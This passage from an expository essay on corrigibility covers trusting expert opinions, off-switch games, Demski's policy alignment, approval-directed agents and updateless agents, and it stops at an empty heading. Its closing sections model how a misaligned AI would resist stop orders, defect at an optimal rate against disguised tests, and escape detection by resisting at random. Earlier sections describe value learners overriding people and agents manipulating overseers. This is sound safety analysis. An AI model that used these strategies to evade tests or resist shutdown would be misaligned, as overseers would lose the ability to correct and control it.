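In a choice between two options, *X* and *Y*, the expert picks *X* when she expects *X* − *Y* to be at least zero. A person who totally trusts her would then expect the same, and would likewise agree if she picked *Y*. The person therefore has nothing to gain by making the choice themselves.

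Conversely, a person can do worse by delegating when total trust fails. Suppose that when an adviser estimates an investment will return at least £100, her client expects only £80. The adviser must choose between the investment and a certain £90, and she never gives estimates between £90 and £100. She will therefore invest only when her estimate is at least £100. In those cases the client would prefer the £90, so the client does better by always taking the certain payment than by delegating.

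A person can trust each of an expert's probabilities individually and still expect to lose by letting the expert decide. Dorst and colleagues construct a case with three possible states in which a person trusts all the expert's probabilities, including conditional ones. Whatever opinion the expert turns out to hold, they would favour a gamble that pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on the state, but the person expects to lose 0.26 on it.

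Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as oneself by *every* reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if anybody using it expects their own estimates to do better than any other particular estimates. Molinari (2023) gives a short proof of the equivalence in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, measuring inaccuracy by the gambles a person wrongly accepts or refuses. Expecting the expert to do better on a single measure, such as squared error, doesn't guarantee total trust.

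### Using a machine's opinion without handing over the decision

The theorem compares delegating a decision with making it before hearing the expert. A person who can hear a machine's opinion first might prefer to combine it with her own evidence. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) defends this approach against the view that a reliable machine's verdict should replace the user's own reasons.

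The argument for replacement is that if a machine has a better track record than its user, adding the user's opinion might only make the result worse. Suppose a machine distinguishes two equally likely diseases correctly 95 percent of the time, a doctor does so 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right with probability 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 83 percent. The doctor should follow the machine in these cases, but she reaches the same conclusion by weighing the two opinions.

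Now suppose the doctor has a test result that the machine hasn't seen, and the test is 98 percent reliable. If the test and the machine disagree, the machine is right with probability 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or about 28 percent, so she would be making a mistake if she replaced her own reasons with the machine's verdict.

Lange's rule is to defer by default but to hold back or reconsider in four situations:

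- The question lies outside the area where people have validated the machine.
- There is evidence that the machine is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable human or machine disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the machine plausibly didn't consider.

Good's theorem implies that weighing evidence correctly can't make a person's expected result worse. The track-record argument is therefore strongest for people who weigh evidence badly, for example by giving their own hunches too much weight. Lange worries about people giving AI systems too much weight, because these systems can seem infallible and often give no sign of when they are wrong. He also argues that people who keep using their own judgement are less likely to lose their expertise.

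### When values differ

Herrmann and colleagues extend the theorem to a machine whose values may differ from the person's. They assume the machine is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that any two available acts can be combined into one that follows the first in some states and the second in the others. They also make technical assumptions about ties and the available outcomes.

They prove that the person then welcomes delegating every decision only if she would agree with the machine's preferences once she learned its beliefs and values. If learning these would make her prefer one act to another, the machine must prefer it too. Whenever the machine finds one event more probable than another, she must also be at least as confident in the first as in the second. This requires near-perfect alignment, because if the machine ranks even one pair of acts differently, somebody can construct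 a decision in which only that difference matters.

Suppose a financial adviser earns a £10 commission on one of two funds, and his client knows that the other is worth £5 more to her. He will pick the one with the commission, so she should make this decision herself, however good his other advice is. But if his choices on nine other decisions are each worth £50 more to her than her own would be, letting him make all ten leaves her £445 better off. She can rationally delegate the whole set even though she would rather make one of the decisions herself.

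A person can also welcome delegating every decision in a limited class to an expert she disagrees with. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, she thinks rain is 50 percent likely and will be offered a bet that wins 1 − *x* if it rains and loses *x* if it doesn't. The expert will give rain a probability of either 60 or 40 percent. She thinks he is far too cautious, and that it will certainly rain if he gives 60 percent and certainly won't if he gives 40.

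If *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6, he accepts exactly the winning bets. At *x* = 0.5, delegating is worth 0.25 to her and deciding alone is worth nothing. They would both always accept if *x* were below 0.4 and always refuse if it were above 0.6, so she can't lose by delegating these bets. But if she knew that he had said 60 percent, she would want to accept a bet at *x* = 0.9 that he would refuse. This disagreement is about probabilities, but it shows how two people can still disagree when one defers to the other only on a restricted class of decisions.

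### When the machine faces different problems

A machine may also have options that a person doesn't. Herrmann and colleagues call this its *reach*. In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values. Each meets a box at random and decides whether to open it. Each box contains one of the listed payoffs, all equally likely.

| Possible payoffs | Expected value of opening | Who can meet this box |
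|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob only |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob only |

Both leave the third box shut, so Alice expects (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.67, and Bob expects (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.9. If his winnings go to her, she should delegate to him even if he charges a fee of 1. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a score that also penalises missed opportunities.

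Alice could gain by delegating even to someone who wanted her to do badly, if the worst option available to him was better for her than the best option available to her. But a machine's wider range of options can also be a reason not to delegate to it. It may be able to use sophisticated manipulation, or may start high-stakes automated negotiations that a person would never have entered. Someone who totally trusts a machine's beliefs might still be better off without it if it would face worse problems than she would.

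If the same kind of decision comes up repeatedly, a person can try both delegating and deciding for herself and see which works better. This is less useful as the stakes rise, since a single trial could be disastrous.

### Could a machine totally trust a person?

Total trust might also define a machine's deference to a human. The machine would count as deferential if it expected the human's decisions to be at least as good as its own on every question. The original theorem requires that the two want the same outcomes, as they do in an assistance game.

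The off-switch game needs only a small part of total trust. Waiting is at least as good as acting at once or switching off exactly when

E[*U* | she lets it proceed] ≥ 0 and E[*U* | she stops it] ≤ 0.

The agent with the photographs fails the second condition when it is 95 percent sure and the owner errs 10 percent of the time, because it still expects deletion to be worth about 3.6 if she says no. In the File Deletion Game, the agent should wait only when the code is modern, because it meets both conditions then and fails both when the code is legacy.

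Total trust on every question would require much more of the human. Because of the equivalence between total trust and expected accuracy, the machine would have to expect her to be at least as accurate as itself about everything, including things it has seen and she hasn't. Dorst and colleagues also prove that the machine's probabilities would have to be an average of the ones it thinks she might have.

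Karl can't meet this condition. He gives pruning a 90 percent chance of suiting the tomatoes, and he may know that Ruth would give it at most 32 percent even if she had seen the other plant. Numbers no higher than 32 percent can't average 90 percent, so he can't totally trust her about pruning.

The human's doubts about herself would also need a particular structure. Each opinion she might have must be an average of the other opinions she thinks might be the expert one and what she would think if she learned that hers was the expert one. If she is certain of something, she must therefore also be certain that the expert is certain of it. A real overseer's opinions may not fit together in this way.

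Total trust does hold, for example, when the human started with the machine's prior, updates correctly and has seen everything the machine has seen. Similarly, Garber and colleagues show that an agent can always wait if its observations add nothing to the human's. But total trust usually fails when the machine knows more than its overseer, so defining deference as total trust doesn't solve the problem of fully updated deference.

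A designer could ask for total trust only on whether the machine should stop. This is more plausible, since a person who can't read the code may still know best what she wants. But the File Deletion Game is about this question, and its agent fails the test for legacy code because the user's preferences aren't all that matters.

Total trust also doesn't rule out manipulation. If the machine persuaded the human to adopt all its probabilities, it would totally trust her, because her opinions would match its own. It would then let her make every decision, and she would decide as it wished. So a machine could pass the test without being corrigible.

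Even a machine that fully trusted a person's beliefs might not defer to her on every decision if its values differed from hers. Herrmann and colleagues prove that it would do so only if learning her beliefs and values would make it share her preferences. Policy alignment, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the machine thinks of her beliefs or values.

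## Can an agent choose the policy its overseer would want?

People who build an AI system know they may have made mistakes, and they want the chance to find and correct them. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes an agent that reasons as if from its programmers' point of view. It believes that its design is incomplete and may contain errors, and that it is good for the people outside to correct them. If it calculates that some drastic action would be enormously valuable, it distrusts the calculation and asks its programmers before acting.

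The agent also has to doubt its own predictions of what its overseer would say. Otherwise it could predict the overseer's correction, apply that correction to itself and never consult the overseer. The hard problem of corrigibility is to build an agent that reasons like this.

Simple attempts to formalize the idea treat the human as a source of information about the right utility function, so the agent's behavior depends on what it assumes about her.

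| What the agent assumes | What it has reason to do |
|---|---|
| She knows her utility function and knows about the agent | Wait for her to write the function down, for instance as a computer program |
| She knows her utility function but not that the agent is watching | Arrange moral dilemmas for her, because her choices in them reveal more |
| She discovers her utility function gradually | Keep her alive as an instrument for detecting moral facts |
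| It could learn faster by examining her brain | Take her brain apart, then carry on without her |

None of these agents is corrigible. The first needs the overseer to do something nobody knows how to do. The others rely on their own rules for interpreting her, and she can't correct the agents if those rules are wrong, which is again the problem of fully updated deference.

Arbital suggests that corrigibility might still have a simple core, even though human values are complicated. Aliens who wanted to build a corrigible AI might need the same principle that people do. An AI could perhaps learn this principle by imagining that it was an error-prone builder of another AI and had to decide how that AI should behave. However, Arbital expresses unease about relying on the principle if nobody could formalise and check it, because an AI that seemed corrigible in testing might apply it differently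 once it became more intelligent. Arbital therefore also recommends separate safeguards, such as a suspend button.

Christiano doesn't share this worry in *Corrigibility*. He expects the principle to shape how the agent reasons, whereas the worry on Arbital is about a principle that the agent thinks about and might reconsider. He gives roughly even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance. According to *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, simple definitions have so far had problems even in toy models.

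### The formula

Abram Demski's *Policy Alignment* formalizes one part of the idea. The AI evaluates its actions using the overseer's beliefs in place of its own.

Suppose a robot is helping a perfectly rational human with probabilities P_H and utility function U_H. Let *e* be the robot's epistemic state, meaning everything it has observed, calculated and come to believe. Let *a*(*i*, *e*) be the proposition that the robot takes action *i* when it is in state *e*. The human would like the robot to take the action *i* that maximises

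Σ P_H(*s* | *a*(*i*, *e*)) · U_H(*s*),

where the sum runs over every complete description *s* of the world. She doesn't have to know that the robot is in state *e*. She treats *e* as one of the states it might reach and asks what she would want it to do there.

Before Ruth goes on holiday, for example, she could ask what Karl should do if he sees a hard-pruned plant of the same kind thriving in another garden. She believes there is a 0.045 probability that he sees one and pruning suits the variety, and a 0.095 probability that he sees one and it doesn't. If his policy is to prune only in that case, she expects 0.86 × 10 + 0.045 × 14 + 0.095 × 0 = 9.23 kilos. If he always leaves the bed alone, she expects 10, so she wants him to leave it alone even if he sees such a plant.

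Ruth hasn't updated on the plant, but she gets the same answer as if she had. The difference of 0.77 kilos is the 0.14 probability that he sees the plant multiplied by the 5.5 kilos she would then expect to lose from pruning.

The robot can't observe P_H or U_H directly. Demski uses the term "policy alignment" for any attempt to approximate the formula. A value learner also tries to learn U_H but uses its own probabilities instead of P_H.

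Policy alignment came out of a conversation between Demski and the AI researcher Andrew Critch, and it closely resembles updateless choice. An updateless agent judges every action from its own prior to avoid conflicts between its earlier and later selves, and policy alignment uses the human's prior in the same way to avoid conflicts between the AI and the human. Demski's examples therefore use a value learner that is also updateless, which rules out updating as the cause of its failures.

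### Why the robot needn't separate beliefs from utilities

A value learner has to separate a person's beliefs from her desires, and her choices don't reveal which is which. If she takes no precautions against an event, she may think it very unlikely or not care much about its consequences. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker showed that the same preferences always fit many combinations of probabilities and utilities. Demski calls the change from one combination to another *Jeffrey-Bolker rotation*.

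A simple version works as follows. Set the scale of utility so that the person's overall expected utility is zero, and choose a number *c* small enough that 1 + *c*U(*s*) is always positive. Then replace her probabilities and utilities with

P′(*s*) = P(*s*)(1 + *c*U(*s*)) and U′(*s*) = U(*s*) / (1 + *c*U(*s*)).

An option with expected utility *V* now has expected utility *V* / (1 + *cV*). This increases with *V*, so her options stay in the same order.

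Suppose a homeowner hasn't decided whether to repair her roof before winter. Jeffrey's theory assigns probabilities to her own acts as well as to the weather. The table describes her in two ways, with *c* = 0.1.

| Outcome | Probability (first description) | Utility (first) | Probability (second description) | Utility (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs, storm | 0.25 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.67 |
| Repairs, no storm | 0.25 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.67 |
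| Doesn't repair, storm | 0.25 | −8 | 0.05 | −40 |
| Doesn't repair, no storm | 0.25 | 4 | 0.35 | 2.86 |

In the first description, a storm has a probability of one half and would do moderate damage to an unrepaired roof. Repairing is worth 2 and not repairing is worth −2. In the second, a storm has a probability of one in eight if she doesn't repair the roof, but it would be a disaster. Repairing is worth 1.67 and not repairing is worth −2.5. She repairs the roof under both descriptions.

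Suppose a robot assigns a 10 percent probability to a storm. A value learner that has settled on the first set of utilities values leaving the roof alone at 0.1 × (−8) + 0.9 × 4 = 2.8, which is better than repairing it, so it leaves the roof alone. With the second set, leaving the roof alone is worth about −1.4, so it repairs the roof. A policy-aligned robot repairs the roof under either description, because it needs only her ranking of the options.

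Rohin Shah, discussing the proposal with Demski in the comments, suspected that the two quantities really differ. He suggested that probabilities change in response to new information, while ideal utilities don't. But this doesn't distinguish the two descriptions of the homeowner. If she hears a weather forecast and updates her probabilities in the ordinary way, she still ranks her options in the same order under both descriptions.

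An assumption about her beliefs can distinguish the two descriptions. In the second, she believes a storm is 50 percent likely if she repairs the roof and 12.5 percent likely if she doesn't. This description can be ruled out by anyone who knows that she doesn't think roof repairs affect the weather. A value learner needs such assumptions as well as evidence about her choices.

Policy alignment still faces a related difficulty. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has argued that people's behavior is consistent with any values, given the right assumptions about how irrational people are. Demski accepts that real people's beliefs are probably inconsistent, so a policy-aligned AI would still have to decide which beliefs to treat as mistakes.

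### A digit of pi that only the AI knows

Demski's first case against value learning is a version of counterfactual mugging in which a digit of pi replaces the coin. The AI starts with the first million digits of pi in its memory, while the human knows no more than a hundred. Suppose Omega uses the 500,000th digit. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the AI for $100. If it is even, Omega pays the AI the usual $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid had the digit been odd.

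Suppose the digit is odd. The AI's prior already includes this fact, so even an updateless value learner expects to lose $100 by paying and refuses. The human gives odd and even equal probability, so she values a policy of paying at $4,950 and would want the AI to pay. If Omega approached her instead, the value learner might try to stop her from taking part.

Shah thought the value learner was doing the right thing, since it would save the overseer from a certain loss. He also found it strange that she would refuse to pay if she knew the digit, yet would want an AI that knows the digit to pay on her behalf.

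Demski replied that the answer depends on the prior. If the human's prior predicted that Omega would ask for money, she would have no reason to pay. Her prior doesn't predict this, so she counts the possibility that the digit is even, and Omega's payment in that case depends on what the AI would do if the digit were odd. This argument won't persuade anyone who would refuse to pay in the original problem. The pi version is also harder to accept, because the digit could never have been even.

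Demski therefore offered a case with a clearer loss. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take only half of the contents, and $10 otherwise. The AI's memory includes a proof of what Omega does. A value learner treats the amount as settled and takes everything, so it gets $10. The human hasn't seen the proof, so she treats the AI's choice as evidence of what the box contains. She expects $500 if the AI takes half and $10 if it takes everything, and she wants it to take half. (Demski's comment has the policy-aligned agent taking all the money, but Shah asked whether he meant half, and the argument needs half.)

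Shah replied that a proof of Omega's prediction also proves what the AI will do, so the AI has nothing left to decide. Demski answered that the AI might not recognise this, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. Shah also pointed out that a value learner with a good decision theory could get the $500 if the proof weren't in its prior. Demski agreed, provided its designers could remove the proof while leaving the AI enough knowledge to understand the situation. He thinks the human's prior is the natural one to use instead.

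### A plan that looks good only to the AI

In the other case, which has no predictor, the AI and the human disagree about how likely a plan is to turn out well, and they would still disagree if she had all the AI's evidence. The plan is worth +10 to people if it turns out well and −20 if it turns out badly, and doing nothing is worth 0. The AI has learned these values correctly.

| | Probability that the plan turns out well | Expected value of the plan |
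|---|---|---|
| By the AI's beliefs | 0.9 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 |
| By the human's beliefs, given the AI's evidence | 0.3 | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11 |

There is no time to test who is right. A value learner carries out the plan, and a policy-aligned agent doesn't.

Demski admits that a value learner would try to prevent such a situation, because people's utility function includes their wish to be involved in big decisions about their future. If going ahead against their wishes lowered the plan's value by 8, the value learner would expect a value of −1 and drop the plan. But if the stakes were ten times as high, the plan would be worth 70 by the AI's beliefs, and the same loss of 8 would no longer be enough to stop it.

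In general, a confident enough value learner can always resist people, since it can conclude that their opposition to a good plan is irrational. A policy-aligned agent can think that the plan is good and still hold back because people would want it to. But nothing guarantees that it will expect them to want this. Demski suggests biasing its learning so that it needs a lot of evidence before concluding that people don't want it to be corrigible in a particular case.

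The AI also has to use its own beliefs, which could be wrong, to estimate what the human believes. Suppose it can't tell whether she would give the plan a probability of 0.3 or 0.9. It should then go ahead only if the chance that she would say 0.9 is above 11/18, or about 61 percent. Demski finds an error about her beliefs less worrying than an error about the plan itself. An AI can often tell that people would object to something, even if it can't tell whether they would be right.

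Another commenter preferred a compromise in which the AI uses its own beliefs but asks for clarification when its choice differs too much from what policy alignment recommends. This would catch the plan above if there were time to ask. Demski also considered whether a value learner might turn itself into a policy-aligned agent because people would prefer one. He doubted it but wasn't sure.

### When do the two approaches agree?

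Value learning and policy alignment choose the same action in state *e* if two conditions hold.

The first is that the AI's action in *e* matters only if *e* occurs. It doesn't affect how likely *e* is or what happens otherwise. Let V_H(*i*) be the utility the human expects if *e* occurs and the AI takes action *i*, and let *K* be the utility she expects if *e* doesn't occur. Demski's formula then becomes

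P_H(*e*) · V_H(*i*) + (1 − P_H(*e*)) · *K*.

Only V_H(*i*) depends on the action, so a policy-aligned agent takes the action with the highest V_H(*i*). By the same reasoning, a value learner takes the action with the highest V_R(*i*), its own estimate.

The second condition is that the human expects the AI's estimates to be right, so that V_H(*i*) = V_R(*i*) for every available action. Since *e* includes the AI's estimates, this means that if she learned that the AI expected an action to be worth 7, she would expect it to be worth 7 too. This is reflection, applied to the AI's estimates of its own actions. The two approaches then rank the actions identically. (They also agree if the estimates differ but the same action comes out on top.)

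| Case | Does the action matter only if *e* occurs? | Does the human accept the AI's estimates? |
|---|---|---|
| Digit of pi | No, it affects what Omega would pay on an even digit | Yes |
| Box with $10 or $1,000 | No, it affects how much Omega puts in | Yes |
| Disputed plan | Yes | No, she expects −11 and the AI expects 7 |
| Pruning the tomatoes | Yes | No, Ruth expects 4.5 kilos and Karl expects 12.6 |

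The second condition probably fails much more often than the first. A difference of opinion is enough to make it fail, whereas the first fails only when something like a predictor or a copy of the AI is involved.

Whether the second condition holds depends on what the human thinks of the AI. Suppose she has a record of earlier plans that the AI was 90 percent sure about, and she treats the new plan as another of the same kind. If 85 percent of them turned out well, she values the new plan at 5.5 and wants the AI to go ahead. If only 60 percent did, she values it at −2 and doesn't want it to. Demski goes further and says that if a person trusts any procedure's beliefs more than her own, the AI can use that procedure's probabilities, because she would prefer that.

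### Can people benefit from what the AI knows?

Shah objected that an AI with the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket whatever its owner thinks. In this case, the owner needs very little trust in the AI. If the ticket costs $2, the prize is $1 million and she cares about expected money, she wants the AI to buy whenever there is more than a 1 in 500,000 chance that it knows the numbers. If the ticket cost $100,000, the chance would have to be above 10 percent.

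Demski replied that whether the AI buys tickets depends on how well calibrated its owner thinks it is. Demski added that an AI that buys them no matter how deluded people think it is wouldn't be very corrigible.

Shah then suggested that all of Demski's examples show only that it is hard to maximize a utility function well, even for an AI that knows the right one. He would be happy with an AI that had the true utility function and a perfect prior, even if it could never justify itself to anyone. Demski, who wants people to have a good argument for trusting an AI, said they would have no reason to trust this one, and might reasonably decide that it was overconfident and want to shut it down. In practice their views are closer, because Shah doesn't think a perfect prior is achievable and generally favors approaches like policy alignment.

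Shah also asked how a policy-aligned AI could do better than people. An AI that copies what people would do can't be more intelligent than they are. It might explain a plan and win their approval, but then it has changed the beliefs it was supposed to follow. Shah described this as "alignment to a thing that I can manipulate".

Demski answered that the AI can use more computing power to search for plans that score well by the human's own beliefs and utilities, and that it could also run a planning program she trusts and tell her the answers. Another commenter doubted that the second idea would work, because the particular answer the AI gives is unlikely to be right according to the human's beliefs.

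Demski said he would try to write a proof, but the formula already suggests an answer. Suppose a manager has 1,000 possible delivery schedules, one of which is best, and the AI's planning program has picked number 417. The formula depends on what she would want the AI to say *in the state where its program has picked 417*. If she thinks the program is right 95 percent of the time, she wants the AI to say 417, even though without the program she would give that schedule only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best.

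This works because the manager can understand the relevant part of the AI's state. A real system's state may include a huge stream of data that nobody could interpret, and a person has no considered view about what the system should do in each case. Demski proposes that the AI choose among short descriptions of policies that people can understand. He isn't satisfied with this, since people could still fail to understand a policy written as a computer program, and it is unclear what would make a simplified description correct.

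### Approval-directed agents

Christiano had already proposed a similar kind of agent in 2014. An *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. On Arbital, he groups it with two other designs under the name *act-based agents*:

- Approval-directed agents take the action the user would most approve of.
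- Imitation learners take the action the user would tell them to take.
- Narrow value learners take the action the user would prefer them to take.

All three are guided by people's short-term preferences about what the agent does, whereas an ordinary value learner tries to bring about the outcomes people want in the long run. Like policy alignment, approval-direction limits the agent to actions that look good to the overseer. In chess, the agent would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, even if it knew better ones. Demski sees similarities but thinks the two ideas differ enough to need different names. Policy alignment uses the probabilities and utilities of an ideally rational human, while approval-direction uses a rating that a real person would give.

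The overseer has to choose his ratings with care. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks there is a 1 percent chance the bridge will collapse and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If he gives the best action a rating of 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. Suppose he instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.999 to a detour and 0 to a crossing that ends in collapse. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour has 0.999, so the agent takes the detour.

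Christiano thinks approval-directed agents cope well with mistakes in their design. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* gives the example of an apathetic overseer who barely looks at the actions he rates. The resulting agent would do lazy work, which people would soon notice, whereas an agent with the wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem.

Christiano makes a similar argument about corrigibility. If an agent wants what its overseer wants only because that serves its own long-term goals, a small difference in values can turn the two into adversaries. An act-based agent that has learned the overseer's preferences only roughly can still tell that the overseer would like it to learn them better. It would also build successors that share the overseer's preferences instead of its own flawed version of them. Christiano therefore thinks designers only have to get close enough, because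 a corrigible agent will help correct the remaining errors.

This depends on the agent correctly predicting some preferences from the start, such as people's wish not to be misled. Christiano thinks it is easier to predict whether someone would object to a deceptive plan than to invent the plan. But he grants that an agent that *learns* to be corrigible can still fail if its learning is unreliable, for instance in situations unlike its training.

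An agent that seeks high ratings might manipulate the person who gives them. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) explains how approval-direction is supposed to prevent this. The agent scores a plan by what the overseer would think of it now, before carrying it out. A plan to brainwash the overseer would make him approve of everything later, but it gets a low score because he would disapprove of it now.

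The essay describes two obstacles. First, an AI might consider billions of plans, far too many for a person to inspect, so it needs a learned imitation of the overseer, which could be wrong in ways that matter. Second, the imitation is limited to what the overseer knows. If the AI is inventing new technology and has an idea the overseer wouldn't understand, neither he nor the imitation can evaluate it.

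The essay finds a similar mechanism in human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend wants her approval, but he doesn't want to win it by tricking her into thinking he is honest, because he imagines what she would think of the trick. This is evidence that imagined approval can restrain an intelligent being. It is weaker evidence about machines, and the essay offers no plan for building an AI that works this way.

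### Whose decision theory does the agent follow?

In approval-directed agency, the overseer uses a decision theory to score actions, and the agent uses a decision theory to choose the action with the best expected score. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) worked out which theory determines what the agent does when the two conflict.

Causal and evidential decision theory imply different choices in Newcomb's problem, the original version of the two-box case that Schwarz discusses. One box contains $1,000. The other is closed, and a predictor has put $1 million in it if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The predictor is right 90 percent of the time.

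Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, because its expected payoff is $900,000, compared with $101,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. For example, if the million is in the closed box with probability 0.5, the causal theory values one box at $500,000 and both at $501,000.

Oesterheld compares two ways of overseeing the agent. In the first, the overseer sees how much money the agent has made before she scores it. The score then depends only on the money, so her decision theory doesn't matter. An evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both.

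In the second case, the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. The agent's action directly causes its score, so even a causal agent takes one box. A causal overseer gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, so even an evidential agent takes both.

| Agent | Overseer | She sees the money | She sees only the action |
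|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Causal | Evidential | Both boxes | One box |
| Evidential | Causal | One box | Both boxes |
| Evidential | Evidential | One box | One box |

The proof uses the fact that an agent can't expect better information to move an estimate in any particular direction. Let *R* be the score, *U* the utility of the outcome, and *I* everything the overseer knows apart from the action *a*. If both follow evidential decision theory, then

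E[*R* | *a*] = E[E[*U* | *a*, *I*] | *a*] = E[*U* | *a*].

The agent's expected score therefore equals the utility it would expect if it had the overseer's goal. Oesterheld proves the result for the other combinations similarly.

A causal overseer who sees only the action agrees that an agent that took both boxes has probably made only about $1,000. But if she scores it on that basis, she teaches it to take one box, which she thinks is irrational. To teach it to take both, she has to give scores that don't match her best estimate of the result.

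Oesterheld assumes that there is a single decision, that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, and that the agent follows one of these two theories. The second assumption rules out cases like the digit of pi. He leaves open which theory, if either, describes AI systems that learn from numerical rewards (reinforcement learning).

Demski's formula resembles the second kind of oversight because it evaluates the action by the human's beliefs rather than by its result. It also uses her decision theory. The version above is evidential, but Demski allows a causal version for a human who uses causal decision theory.

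Oesterheld concludes that if designers want the overseer's theory to settle such questions, the overseer must score the agent before she sees the result. Her scores will then be less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If she looks at both the action and the result, designers must ensure that she and the agent follow the same theory.

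## Whose prior should an updateless agent use?

Under policy alignment, the agent judges its actions from the human's prior. It might seem that an updateless agent would defer even if it used its own prior, and so avoid the problem of fully updated deference. It never gives up its prior, so it might keep treating people's goals as uncertain.

This doesn't work, because a policy can depend on what the agent observes. One such policy is "watch the humans, then maximise whatever they turn out to want", and an updateless agent can compare it with the alternatives before it has watched anyone. In Yudkowsky's three-function example, this policy is worth 0.95 by the agent's prior, while shutting down is worth 0.70. No predictor or copy links the branches of that example, so an updateless agent has the same reason to disable the switch as an agent that updates.

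### Deploying only agents that would comply

An updateless agent can have reason to comply with an order to stop if its designer can predict whether it would resist. Suppose she predicts how each agent she builds would respond to the order, and deploys only those she expects to comply. By its own goals, an agent gets 6 if it is deployed and complies, 10 if it is deployed and resists, and 0 if it is never deployed. If she detects a resisting agent with probability *d*, a policy of resisting is worth 10(1 − *d*) and a policy of complying is worth 6. An updateless agent therefore complies if *d* is above 0.4.

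An agent that updates doesn't comply. Once it is in use, it knows that the designer has already made her prediction, so it gets 10 by not complying and only 6 by complying. If *d* is 0.7, agents like this get only 3 on average because the designer rejects most of them, but that low average gives the agents she accepts no reason to comply.

The example has the same structure as Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. In the version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a traveller is dying of thirst in the desert. Omega will drive him to the city only if it predicts that he will pay $1,000 when they arrive. Once in the city, he would be better off keeping the money, but if Omega predicts that he will keep it, it leaves him in the desert.

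The figure of 0.4 holds only if the designer never rejects a compliant agent by mistake. If she does so with probability *f*, complying is worth only 6(1 − *f*), and *d* has to be above 0.4 + 0.6*f*. If she rejects both kinds of agent equally often, as she would if she couldn't understand the agent and had to guess, no value of *d* is high enough.

It also assumes that the agent either always complies or always resists. Suppose the designer runs one trial, which catches the agent with probability *d* if it resists during the trial. An agent that resists at random with probability *r* passes with probability 1 − *dr* and then has an expected payoff of 6 + 4*r*. If *d* is 0.5, resisting a quarter of the time is worth 0.875 × 7, or about 6.1, slightly more than the 6 it expects from always complying.

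| Situation | Detection probability needed for full compliance |
|---|---|
| Original example | Above 40% |
| Designer wrongly rejects 20% of compliant agents | Above 52% |
| Agent can resist at random, with one trial | At least 67% |
| Resisting is worth 100 instead of 10 | Above 94% |

The last row is a problem for capable agents, which may have more to gain by resisting and may also be harder to predict.

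The agent also estimates these quantities from its own prior. An agent that estimates *d* at 0.3 will resist even if the designer actually detects nine out of ten resisting agents, and she will deploy the one she misses.

### Tests that look like deployment

Published versions of this argument replace the prediction with tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) considers a misaligned AI that can't tell testing from deployment by any means, including by remembering its tests. Suppose resisting in deployment is worth 1 to the AI, complying is worth *u*, and failing a test means that it gets 0. If the company runs *N* tests, the AI's best probability of defecting each time is

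*p* = 1 − (1 / (1 − *u*)) · (*N* / (*N* + 1)),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

If complying is worth nothing to the AI and there are 1,000 tests, the AI should defect about 0.1 percent of the time. It then has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least one test. If it passes them all, it will still comply 99.9 percent of the time in deployment.

The AI never defects if *u* is at least 1/(*N* + 1). With payoffs of 6 and 10, *u* is 0.6, so one test is enough. If resisting is worth 100, *u* falls to 0.06 and the company needs 16 tests.

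*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) finds the same two benefits when a simulator tests an agent repeatedly. The tests screen out misaligned agents, because the chance of escaping notice shrinks exponentially with the number of tests. An agent that misbehaves 1 percent of the time has about a 0.7 percent chance of passing 500 tests. The tests also deter the remaining agents from misbehaving, since they would very likely be caught. According to *Friend or Foe* (2025), Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that a principal who can run enough disguised tests on an AI with imperfect recall gets the best achievable result.

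An ordinary agent also complies here, because it never learns that it is in deployment and so has nothing to update on. Updatelessness matters only if the agent can recognise deployment, because an ordinary agent would then start to resist. A designer who can't disguise her tests perfectly might therefore also want the agent to be updateless.

She would still have to make sure the agent keeps to its policy. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni defends *time-slice rationality*, the view that a person's earlier and later selves are separate decision-makers. The later self should do what is best by its own evidence and isn't bound by an earlier intention. DiGiovanni imagines that the hitchhiker's mother, who cares about his survival as much as he does, meets him and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. Her son is already safe, so she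 has no reason to do it, and on this view he has no more reason to pay than she does.

DiGiovanni accepts that an agent that really can bind its later self should do so, and that it might even be worth convincing itself beforehand that updatelessness is rational. But a designer can't rely on the agent's intention to comply, since the agent may sincerely intend to comply and then reconsider.

An agent that complies in order to get deployed will comply only as much as deployment requires, so it also has no reason to comply in situations where the designer couldn't have predicted or tested its behavior.

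### Choosing a prior

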